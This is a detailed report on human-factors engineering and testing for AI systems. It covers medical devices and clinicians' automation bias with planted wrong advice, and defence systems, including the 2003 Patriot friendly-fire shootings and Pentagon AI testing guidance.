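Hospitals are well ahead of airlines in using AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled medical devices, most of them for reading scans. Medicine also has long-standing rules on testing devices with users, and researchers have run experiments in which clinicians received wrong advice from an AI.

### IEC 62366-1 and critical tasks

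IEC 62366-1, published in 2015 and amended in 2020, is the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. Under the standard, the manufacturer first writes down who will use the device, for what purpose and where. It then identifies the interface features that affect safety, foreseeable user errors, and the scenarios in which they could cause harm. It runs formative tests while developing the interface, and selects scenarios for a summative test of the finished version. The standard does not specify how many participants the tests need.

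Manufacturers have to control the risks of normal use, which includes mistakes, but not those of "abnormal use", which roughly means deliberate misuse that no reasonable change to the interface could prevent. A nurse who silences the insulin pump's alarm by accident has made a use error, while one who tapes over the speaker is probably using the pump abnormally. A nurse's decision to stop checking the doses because they have been right for months is harder to classify, because the nurse chose to skip the check but the design encouraged it. A manufacturer that classifies this as abnormal use can leave it out of the test.

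The FDA recognises the standard and set out its own expectations in 2016 guidance that centres on critical tasks. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it, could seriously harm the patient or the user, where harm includes compromised medical care. Manufacturers find these tasks with a use-related risk analysis, which lists the possible errors for each task and the worst harm that could follow. These rows for the pump are illustrative.

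| Task | Possible use error | Possible harm | Critical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the barcodes | The nurse scans the wrong patient's wristband | A patient who does not need insulin receives it | Yes |
| Judge whether the dose changes suit the patient | The nurse accepts a dose that is too low for a patient with sepsis | The patient goes without adequate treatment | Yes |
| Choose a rate after an alarm | The nurse takes a forecast for a measured reading | The blood sugar falls dangerously low | Yes |
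| Save the dose record after treatment | The nurse saves it twice | None | No |

The FDA bases this choice on severity alone, because the probability of a use error is very hard to estimate and some errors only appear once people use the device. This avoids the weakness of Annett and Duncan's p × c rule, which depends on estimating that probability.

The summative test then includes the critical tasks. The FDA suggests at least 15 participants per user group, a minimum that draws on *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003). In that study, Laura Faulkner had 60 people use one office program and then drew random groups from the results. Every group of 15 found at least 90% of the known problems, while some groups of five found only 55%.

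The case in the second row of the table is the hardest to test because the manufacturer has to deliberately introduce a wrong dose. The 2016 guidance predates most AI devices and doesn't explain how to do this.

### What the FDA asks of AI

The FDA has since addressed AI more directly, though not in a single document.

| Guidance | Published | Relevance to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human factors information in marketing submissions | December 2022, as a draft | Sets out how much human factors evidence to submit, with no separate rules for AI |
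| AI-enabled device software functions | January 2025, as a draft | Asks manufacturers to describe the interface and how the AI's output fits into clinical work, and discusses testing whether users can find and understand the information they need |
| Clinical decision support software | January 2026, revising a 2022 version | Explains which software the FDA does not regulate as a device |

The 2022 draft has three categories of submission. A manufacturer sends a full report, including the summative test, if the device has new critical tasks or if a change affects existing ones. A short statement is enough if a new version has the same interface, users, uses, setting, training and labelling as the old one. A device with a retrained model and an unchanged interface could therefore qualify for the short statement, even though nurses might find the model's new errors harder to notice.

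The guidance on decision support interprets a law that Congress passed in 2016. The law exempts software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's decision.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

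The January 2026 revision also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that gives a single recommendation, where only one option is clinically appropriate.

The AI pump is clearly a device, because it analyses a continuous signal and acts on the result. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests an insulin dose might be exempt. The fourth condition requires only that clinicians can review the recommendation, so the safety of exempt software depends on whether they review it and notice when it is wrong.

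### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

The AI Clinician recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis, based on what it learned from intensive care records. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a project that used experts' knowledge to define safety rules for such systems. Another possible safeguard is to explain each recommendation.

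*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which nineteen intensive care physicians in a simulation suite chose doses before and after seeing an AI's advice, some of it unsafe, with four types of explanation. The physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not look appreciably more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. How useful they said an explanation was also didn't correlate with how much they had looked at it. The group was small, and gaze is only a rough guide to thought, but an explanation is unlikely to expose an error if nobody studies it.

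In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of acute breathing failure, with chest X-rays, to diagnose. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. The biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points when its advice came with image-based explanations, which should have exposed the bias because they highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray. The difference between the two drops could have been due to chance.

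Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with planted errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, the loss on the affected cases averaged about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the harm.

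The size of automation bias can vary in imaging experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The least experienced gave the correct rating for 80% of the mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study had no group without suggestions, so part of the drop could be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were somewhat harder to rate.

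The effect was much smaller in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2025). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent but appeared to make the errors larger. Making a first estimate may have protected the experts, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. Writing down an expected dose before looking at the pump's might protect a nurse in the same way.

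All five experiments took place outside ordinary care and presented wrong advice far more often than a good product would, so they do not show how often users would miss an error from an AI that is wrong once in several months.

### SAM: infusions in one English hospital

A nurse who receives wrong advice on a ward must also deal with other patients, drugs and colleagues. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a project that studied this wider work in a 20-bed intensive care unit at a teaching hospital in the English Midlands, before hospitals had autonomous pumps.

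The team used three methods. SHERPA checks each step against a list of errors. FRAM traces how ordinary variation in one activity affects others. SMART, a toolset from the health service's IT body, places a hazard in the middle of a diagram, with barriers meant to prevent it on one side and barriers meant to limit the harm on the other.

According to the University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, each method draws attention to different problems. FRAM might lead a team to ask why written prescriptions are rarely complete. SHERPA would identify a label on the wrong syringe, and SMART would identify a pump that operates outside clinical guidelines without authority.

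The FRAM analysis shows the most about nurses' actual work. Furniss and colleagues met roughly monthly from September 2018 to May 2019 with people from nursing, medicine, pharmacy, IT and safety. They identified 38 functions in seven areas. They left out SHERPA's error types so that the discussion would not return to finding and fixing mistakes.

One patient could be on 10 to 20 infusions at once. There were too few intravenous lines, and some drugs could not share a line. Nurses gave short infusions first, or ran a drug faster than normal to make room for the next. A spike in blood sugar could suddenly raise the priority of insulin. If a patient went for a scan, staff disconnected all but the most critical infusions.

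Double-checking practices also varied. Two nurses often did the check together instead of independently. This saved time and let an experienced nurse see how a colleague was coping, but it also made it easier for both to miss the same error. For a low-risk, urgent drug, the check sometimes came after the infusion had started.

These findings would change the illustrative analysis of the insulin pump. In the analysis, a nurse draws up and dilutes the insulin, but this unit bought insulin ready to administer. The analysis also omits the step of disconnecting the insulin before a scan, when the pump might record doses that never reach the patient. The pump's summative test assigns three patients to each nurse, but the unit generally had one nurse for each patient and sometimes two for the sickest.

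SAM ended with six recommendations:

- Developers should consider the patient's experience and relationship with clinicians.
- Hospitals should train clinicians to keep their core skills and understand the AI's limits.
- Hospitals should consider creating specialist AI roles.
- Hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway.
- Designs should support situation awareness, handover and variation in how people work.
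- Regulators should promote existing good practice and create an integrated framework for governing AI safety.

None of these is a performance requirement yet, because none sets a measurable criterion that a pump could fail to meet. To use the fifth, a team would have to rewrite it as something like "the incoming nurse can name every infusion that staff disconnected during the last shift".

The evidence also comes mainly from clinicians on the project team, who were both participants and investigators. They could explain why nurses postpone a check but could not say how often it happens. The work has nonetheless influenced official documents. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data* reports that a draft British standard on healthcare AI, BS 30440, linked to the CIEHF white paper that came from a York project.

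### ASSIST: an AI that listens to emergency calls

ASSIST, the ambulance project that Preston and colleagues singled out, concerned cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each minute of delay before defibrillation cuts the chance of survival by 10%, and call handlers fail to recognise about a quarter of arrests, partly because arrests are rare. In Copenhagen, they make up fewer than 1% of emergency calls, according to *To explain or not to explain?*.

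The Danish company Corti built an AI system that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to signs of cardiac arrest. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to study the system's use in Wales. Two of the paper's six authors worked for Corti.

An AI model's accuracy may not show how much it helps the people using it. In a Danish trial, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) found that the AI alone recognised 85% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for emergency call handlers without alerts. When the AI suspected an arrest, handlers were randomly assigned to receive an alert or not. They recognised 93.1% of these arrests with an alert and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

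Sujan and colleagues suggest that false alarms may have reduced the handlers' confidence in the AI, or that the handlers may already have been too good for an alert to add much. The trial's figures give some support to the second explanation. Handlers without alerts recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the AI flagged, but would have recognised only about 78% if they and the AI had missed arrests independently. This suggests that the AI was mostly flagging calls that people also found easier. Multiplying the two miss rates would therefore have greatly underestimated how many arrests both would miss.

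ASSIST used observation and interviews, organised with the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety (SEIPS) model. As Preston and colleagues explain, the model has six elements, and the analyst looks at how they interact to produce an outcome. The table applies these elements to the ambulance service. The entry for the physical environment is illustrative, and the others are based on the project's plans and reports.

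| SEIPS element | In the ambulance service |
|---|---|
| Persons | The handler, who makes the final decision, and the caller, who has to start resuscitation |
| Tasks | Recognise the arrest, send an ambulance and give instructions by telephone |
| Tools and technology | An AI that Corti had trained on Danish, Swedish, and American and Australian English |
| Organisation | Training in the AI's use, and how to investigate an incident that involves it |
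| Physical environment | Whether a handler in a busy room notices the alert |
| External environment | The need to serve callers in Welsh, and the law on sharing patient data |

The AI could perform poorly on calls in Welsh and still have high average accuracy. Few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so there is little Welsh training data, and those calls would barely affect the overall score. Sujan and colleagues therefore planned to require separate evidence in the safety case that the AI could handle them.

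The team planned to analyse the hazards, turn the clinical requirements into requirements for the AI and its interface, and test the system in a simulation. Planned measures included the time to recognise an arrest, the time to act and the handler's workload. The University of York's *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)* reports that the team completed the interviews and used them to define where and how the AI would operate, and what the clinical system had to achieve.

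The ambulance service had still not deployed the AI when Nigel Rees, its head of research, looked back on the project in the University of York's *More than research*. Existing data-sharing rules did not provide a practical way to deploy it. Rees, Holding and Sujan (2023), in *Information governance as a socio-technical process*, describe the negotiations over which data the developers needed, who would control it and on what legal basis, and recommend starting this work early. Analysing only the handler's tasks would probably have missed this obstacle, which is part of the external environment in SEIPS. Without a deployment, nobody can tell whether the project's requirements would have made the joint system better than the one in the Danish trial.

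### STPA for computer-aided diagnosis

ASSIST began with the workplace, whereas *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) began with the exchange between one clinician and one AI. The paper used STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions, including those that occur when every component works.

They named four losses, including harm to the patient, and five hazards, including over-reliance, unjustified rejection of the AI and unclear explanations. They then drew the control loop, in which the AI gives a diagnosis and an explanation, and the clinician can ask for clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision. From these actions they identified 12 unsafe ones, such as accepting a diagnosis without adequate review, and they worked out 22 loss scenarios that describe how the unsafe actions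 could occur. In one, the explanation is technically correct but does not fit how the clinician thinks about the disease, so the clinician misreads it.

From these results, Hagiwara and colleagues derived six guidelines:

- Make explanations clear.
- Show the system's status and reliability.
- Let clinicians ask for more explanation.
- Encourage appropriate trust.
- Point out disagreement between explanations.
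- Keep the mental workload low.

The guidelines trace back to particular hazards, which makes their purpose easier to see. The safety constraints are the weakest part of the chain. One is that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system, which restates the hazard without giving a designer anything to build or a tester anything to measure.

The prototype interface includes prompts to think again and a score for how well different explanation methods agree. Hagiwara and colleagues tested this score on 40 images of moles and melanomas. Two methods that highlight the important parts of an image chose areas that overlapped very little, with an average score of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two methods that rank medical concepts agreed better, averaging 0.70 on a different measure.

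The paper proposes treating an overlap score of 0.4 or less as a warning. But the scores varied so little around 0.13 that nearly every image would trigger the warning, and clinicians would soon learn to ignore it. In the paper's worked example, the AI confidently labels an unusual mole as melanoma, and a "low" score of 0.363 prompts the clinician to look again, although that score is well above the average. Setting a useful threshold requires knowing how much more often the AI is wrong when the explanations disagree, and 40 images are too few to estimate this well.

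No clinicians took part in this test, and a usability study is still to come. The experiments with wrong advice suggest that the study should include planted errors and a comparison group that does not see the agreement score.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

When an AI system moves a patient's body, misjudged timing can be as dangerous as misplaced trust. MammoBot, a research prototype, uses two robotic arms to support patients who cannot hold the position a mammogram requires. Staff cannot hold these patients in place because of the radiation.

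In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) first mapped the procedure with radiographers, radiologists, roboticists and people with experience of limited mobility. A spinal injuries charity advised on the difficulties patients face. The diagram has eight stages, from starting the system to releasing the patient. It labels each action as manual, automatic or mixed, and the robot can proceed only when stated conditions hold.

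The team wrote initial requirements from this diagram before analysing any hazards. Some are testable, such as responding to the radiographer's commands in under a second and holding the patient's posture to within 5 mm, but others, such as "gentle, smooth movement", are too vague to test.

The next step was SHARD, a relative of HAZOP with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. To illustrate, in the last stage, where the arms relax to release the patient, "early" would mean that they relax before the support team has hold of her, and "omission" that they never relax. The analysts then used STPA to examine unsafe actions in the interaction between the people and the robot.

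Stefanakos and colleagues found that many hazards came from mismatched timing, premature actions and people misreading what the system was doing, with no component at fault. They revised the requirements and added new ones so that safety would depend less on people acting at the right moment or interpreting the robot correctly. This is sensible because a patient may use the robot only once every three years and has no chance to practise.

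So far, the team has tried the prototype on a 50 kg mannequin and a colleague, using a mock-up of the X-ray machine. The mannequin tests confirmed that the robot needs two arms and showed how much weight they must carry. The tests could not show whether an anxious patient would say "stop" in time, or whether the revised requirements prevent the hazards that led to them. The analysis applies only to the design as drawn, so the team will have to repeat parts of it if the finished robot works differently.

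### How much evidence reaches the public

*Use of artificial intelligence in critical care* (Pinsky, Bedoya and colleagues, 2024) states that few clinical AI studies have reported a human factors evaluation, but does not give a count. Research papers are an imperfect guide to approved products, because a manufacturer may have sent the FDA a full human factors report that remains confidential, while the public summary has one sentence on usability or none. Outsiders then cannot tell whether a device passed a demanding test or did not need to take one.

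Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published the DECIDE-AI guideline in 2022 to improve early, small-scale studies in which clinicians use an AI on real patients. These studies come after tests on stored data and before large trials. Pinsky and colleagues compare this stage to the first two phases of a drug trial, when researchers look mainly at safety.

The guideline has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. Several concern the people who use the system. Researchers should report:

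- who the users were and how they became familiar with the AI;
- which human factors methods the study used, and what the usability evaluation found;
- how the AI changed the clinical workflow, and whether people used it as planned;
- how often users agreed with the AI, and why they departed from its advice;
- any significant errors, any harm to patients, and changes to the AI during the study.

For the insulin pump, the fourth item would show how often nurses overrode a dose, but researchers would also need to separate right doses from wrong ones. The guideline covers reporting, so a team can follow it even after a weak evaluation. Its main benefit is that readers can see what the researchers did with users and what they left out.

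## Applications in defence

For decades, armed forces have had weapons that can fire with little human involvement. The best-documented failures involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its software followed programmed rules, but its crews had the same job as many people who now supervise AI.

### The Patriot shootings

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The system sent an electronic identification request and got no reply, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircraft's crew did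 not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and did so, killing both airmen.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the second shooting in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before it fired. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at once. The interceptor searched for the missile, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

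The standby procedure was a sensible precaution, but it created a new way to fail by giving one order two effects. The officer either did not know about the second effect or forgot it under pressure. An analyst using STPA would have looked for this kind of unsafe control action, but commanders had introduced the procedure in the middle of a war.

American and British investigators emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the mistake to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board counted the transponder as one of eight contributing factors. Another was the Patriot software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which covered the many types available worldwide. A narrower definition based on Iraq's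 weapons might have excluded a descending Tornado.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. In the same period, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. American Patriot units fired on coalition aircraft twice, which is only one in 20,500 sorties but 18% of the 11 times those units fired. As with the insulin pump's alerts, errors made up a large share of firings because the base rate of real threats was low.

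### What the crews were left to do

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The resulting review appears in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). It found that Patriot's designers and testers had paid little explicit attention to four matters:

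- which tasks the automation left to the operators;
- whether people could reasonably be expected to do them;
- how to train people for them;
- how reliable the decisions of the equipment and crew would be together.

A task analysis of the monitoring role would have had to address at least the first two. The breakdown below is illustrative, but the last column comes from the inquiries and Hawley's accounts.

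| Operator's task | What it requires | What crews had in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the system has labelled a track hostile | Attention through long periods when nothing happens | A clear symbol on the screen, usually after hours of waiting |
| Check the label | Knowledge of when the system gets labels wrong, and a second source of information | Training that did not focus on spotting false alarms. The Tornado battery also had no direct link to its headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the US |
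| Decide whether to fire or wait | Time, and permission to use it | About a minute, and a doctrine of reacting quickly and engaging early |
| Carry out the decision | Controls and orders with one clear effect | Before the F-18 was hit, an order to get ready that also fired |

The most serious problem was that Patriot crews were supposed to catch the system's errors without knowing what those errors looked like. Operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information did not reach the training courses, and developers did not fully fix the software. Army investigators criticised the training for drilling routines at the expense of judgement.

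The third row matters because waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence says the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may be killed and its radar destroyed, so an analyst could not simply have recommended waiting. The crew needed a way to tell a real missile from a misclassified aircraft within the minute.

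In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned the Army about relying on the automatic mode. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command* (Hawley, 1994) was published nine years before the shootings. Hawley recalls that one of the Army's investigators later said the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened. However, Hawley says that human factors specialists can predict only the kinds of error people will make with a system, not when or how often. The official reviews support the main diagnosis. The Defense Science Board also found that crews had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks, and it called for more operator control.

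The Army later added similar incidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's labels. As of 2017, according to Hawley, the same sorts of error still occurred in tests of new software when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before becoming proficient.

### What procurement rules require

Two American standards cover most of the human factors work in military contracts. MIL-STD-46855 sets out the process. Its 2011 edition, MIL-STD-46855A, requires the contractor to analyse the mission, divide functions between people and equipment, analyse tasks and workload, and test the design. For critical tasks, the analysis includes the information the operator needs, the information available, the time allowed and the feedback after each action. MIL-STD-1472, whose H edition dates from 2020, contains design criteria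 for displays, controls, alarms and workspaces. An engineer can use it to check whether a warning is legible, but not whether the operator has time to act on it.

A contractor has to follow these standards only where the contract requires it, and the buyer can leave parts out. Early versions of both date from the 1960s, well before the Army fielded Patriot in the 1980s, so having a standard did not ensure that anyone properly studied the monitoring role. MANPRINT, the Army's broader programme for fitting equipment to its soldiers, began several years after Patriot entered service.

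Human readiness levels are a newer way to show managers when a system's technology is more mature than the work on how people will use it. The nine-level scale became an American national standard in 2021 and is used alongside the technology readiness levels that procurement officials already apply. The lowest levels cover basic research on the users and their work. At the middle levels, teams test design concepts and then prototypes with users. At the top, people use the system successfully in operations while someone monitors their performance. A radar could be at technology level 9 but have a new operating procedure that no crew has tried. Managers can see this gap by comparing the two scores, provided the tests behind the scores are sound.

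In Britain, JSP 912 contains the Ministry of Defence's policy on human factors integration, and Defence Standard 00-251 turns it into requirements for suppliers. JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, sets out how defence teams should apply the ministry's five ethical principles for AI, which include human-centricity, responsibility and understanding. These principles are not performance requirements, so a project team still has to decide, for example, how many of an AI's wrong labels its operators must catch.

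Doing the work too late can undermine good rules. Hawley describes American procurement as an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix detailed requirements at the start and leave most serious evaluation until the design is nearly complete. By then a project has little time or money to change the division of work. *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a related argument about acquisition and software development, using Patriot as one of four cases. Another is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations identified problems with the ship's navigation software.

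### The Pentagon's guidance on testing AI with people

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) listed human-systems integration among the shortcomings in how the US Air Force tested AI. In May 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced four frameworks for testing AI, including one on human-systems integration. The table applies the four frameworks to an imagined AI that labels aircraft and missiles for an air-defence crew. The questions and measures are illustrative.

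| Framework | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How often is the label wrong? | Error rates on recorded tracks, with friendly and hostile ones counted separately |
| Human-systems integration | Do crews notice wrong labels in time? | The share of planted errors that crews reject, their response times, workload and situation awareness |
| Systems integration | Does information from other units reach the crew? | Delays and lost messages on the data links |
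| Operational | Can a real unit do the whole job in the field? | Right and wrong engagements in an exercise, including one with equipment missing |

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado shows why the last row includes missing equipment. A test with every radio and data link in place would have given the crew information about the airspace that it did not have in Kuwait.

AI changes the test plan partly because testers have less to test against. In *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) explain that testers normally compare software with a specification of what it should do. A learned model has no explicit specification, since its behaviour comes from its data and training objective, and no data set covers everything that can happen in the field. Good results with one set of tracks are therefore weaker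 evidence of how the model will perform on the next. As with the pump, testers have to repeat the work when the model or its data change, and in defence they also have to repeat it when the enemy changes its behaviour.

The plan also has to start earlier. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, notes that these systems and the plans for how units will use them develop together in repeated cycles. It recommends using tests of human-machine teaming and calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability, to inform both and so avoid expensive rework. Hawley had found that the waterfall process lacked something close to this.

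CDAO's human-systems framework is no longer the only guidance on the subject. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect in December 2024 and covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It assigns responsibilities and sets procedures, so it has more authority than a framework. The department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September 2025 and covers systems that remove operators or greatly reduce their role. Both come from the Pentagon's testing offices and are not new editions of the framework, but a team that followed only the framework would miss much of the relevant policy.

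### Interdependence analysis in a naval safety review

The US Navy organisation that certifies weapons as safe has a standard that requires a rigorous check of the code for critical functions, which is impractical for a complex machine learning model. However, a function counts as less critical if a person is involved in it. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) uses interdependence analysis, which records how people and machines depend on each other, to find places where a person could be involved.

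In the worked example, a truck drops off two robots, which follow planned routes and deliver packages to one or two recipients. Nagy and Miller's table lists the capacities each task needs, such as identifying the customer by computer vision, along with the robot component that performs each one and the person who supports it.

The support comes from seven functions of the control screen. The user can:

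- take over manually;
- see what the robot is doing and change who receives the package;
- cancel a delivery;
- check the recipient by eye;
- abort the operation;
- change the likelihood of success that the system requires when it chooses a recipient and delivery approach;
- replace a learned method of recognition or navigation with a traditional one.

A person confirms the customer's identity by looking at the image from the robot. Nagy and Miller conclude that this check reduces the vision system's autonomy, but add that it may not be feasible in other systems, where the Navy may have to accept the risk. A fast missile would be one example.

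Their most useful requirement concerns what the user knows about missing data, which one learned algorithm in the case estimates before the system recommends robots and routes. The screen should show the user where data were missing and how the algorithm filled the gap, because otherwise final approval is "meaningless". Designers can build this into the display, and testers can measure, for example, how many users reject a route when the estimate behind it is poor.

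Nobody ran that test. Nagy and Miller argue from the design of the screen that a person could intervene, and infer that the function is less critical. That inference is weak, because Patriot crews could intervene too. For two of the learned algorithms, the table lists the supporting person as the evaluator, who reviews the system's safety and may not be there when someone uses it. Nagy and Miller rely on the Navy's training to deal with users who introduce errors of their own.

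The analysis is therefore more useful for finding where a human check might go than for justifying a lower safety rating. Nagy and Miller say it does "not completely" solve the Navy's problem. They suggest following up with operational users during the first years of service, and advise against updating training data on ships and aircraft already deployed. If the Navy wanted to lower a rating because of a human check, it could first require evidence that users catch a specified share of planted errors.

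### Human judgement over the use of force

Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Air-defence systems were already subject to a similar requirement, called positive human control. According to Hawley, nobody clearly defined it, and developers thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to meet it.

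*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) defines human control as positive only if the decision to shoot or hold fire comes from conscious problem solving rather than from going along with the machine. Testers can therefore assess control as a matter of performance, by checking whether operators' decisions change when the machine is wrong. To exercise positive control, operators need information, time and authority.

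These needs can conflict. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds and needs all of them: 10 to notice the track, 15 to check its speed and height, 25 to ask headquarters whether a friendly aircraft is nearby, and 10 to decide and act. If a radio relay adds 20 seconds to the call, the crew has to decide without the answer. Moving authority up the chain of command also takes time. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force allowed Patriot units to fire only with its specific approval, which Hawley says was often impractical against ballistic missiles because they arrive too quickly.

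#### The case for engineering and testing it

Kroll and Berzins acknowledge that human supervisors of automation are often ineffective, but consider the causes manageable if designers understand them. The Defense Science Board recommended changes to Patriot's software, displays and training that would give operators more control. Its fuller report also recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

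Testers could assess crews' judgement with a fairly small test, adapting the pump's 14-nurse test to give each of 14 crews one planted false track. The same crews would also have to face real threats, because a crew that never fired would get a perfect score on the false tracks. The test could show whether approval is a real decision, though not that friendly-fire deaths will be rare.

Very few results of this kind are public. The full Defense Science Board report and the Army inquiry reports that Hawley drew on are classified. Hawley reports that errors recurred in later tests but gives no rates. Even the basic facts are uncertain. Hawley's 2007 report says the system misclassified the F-18 itself as a ballistic missile, while the 2017 account says it fired at a false track and hit the F-18 by chance. Armed forces have good reasons to hide a weapon's weaknesses from an enemy, but this secrecy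 prevents outsiders from checking a claim that its operators exercise effective judgement.

#### The case that speed or scale defeats it

If 20 missiles arrived within a minute and a proper decision took 30 seconds, one operator could make two decisions, so the unit would need ten operators, each with a full picture of the airspace. With fewer, operators would have to approve engagements in batches or let some missiles through. Hawley accepts that such a mass attack requires a high level of automation, and warns that operators who supervise too closely could be overwhelmed.

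Hawley also doubts that better training would fully solve the problem in quieter conditions, and calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. Current systems are in a "dangerous middle ground", too unreliable to leave alone but too automated for people to intervene effectively. Hawley still supports highly automated air defence, provided users accept that it makes mistakes, crews train on difficult cases, and developers can revise the design as they learn.

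A mass attack happens too fast for anyone to judge each missile carefully, but someone still decides when to switch the system to automatic, over what area and for how long. That person may have hours to decide, and can consider how many friendly aircraft are flying. In 2003, commanders would have been weighing a few missiles against thousands of friendly flights. A test could give commanders a scenario in which the missile threat fades while friendly traffic grows, and measure how long they take to switch the system out of automatic.
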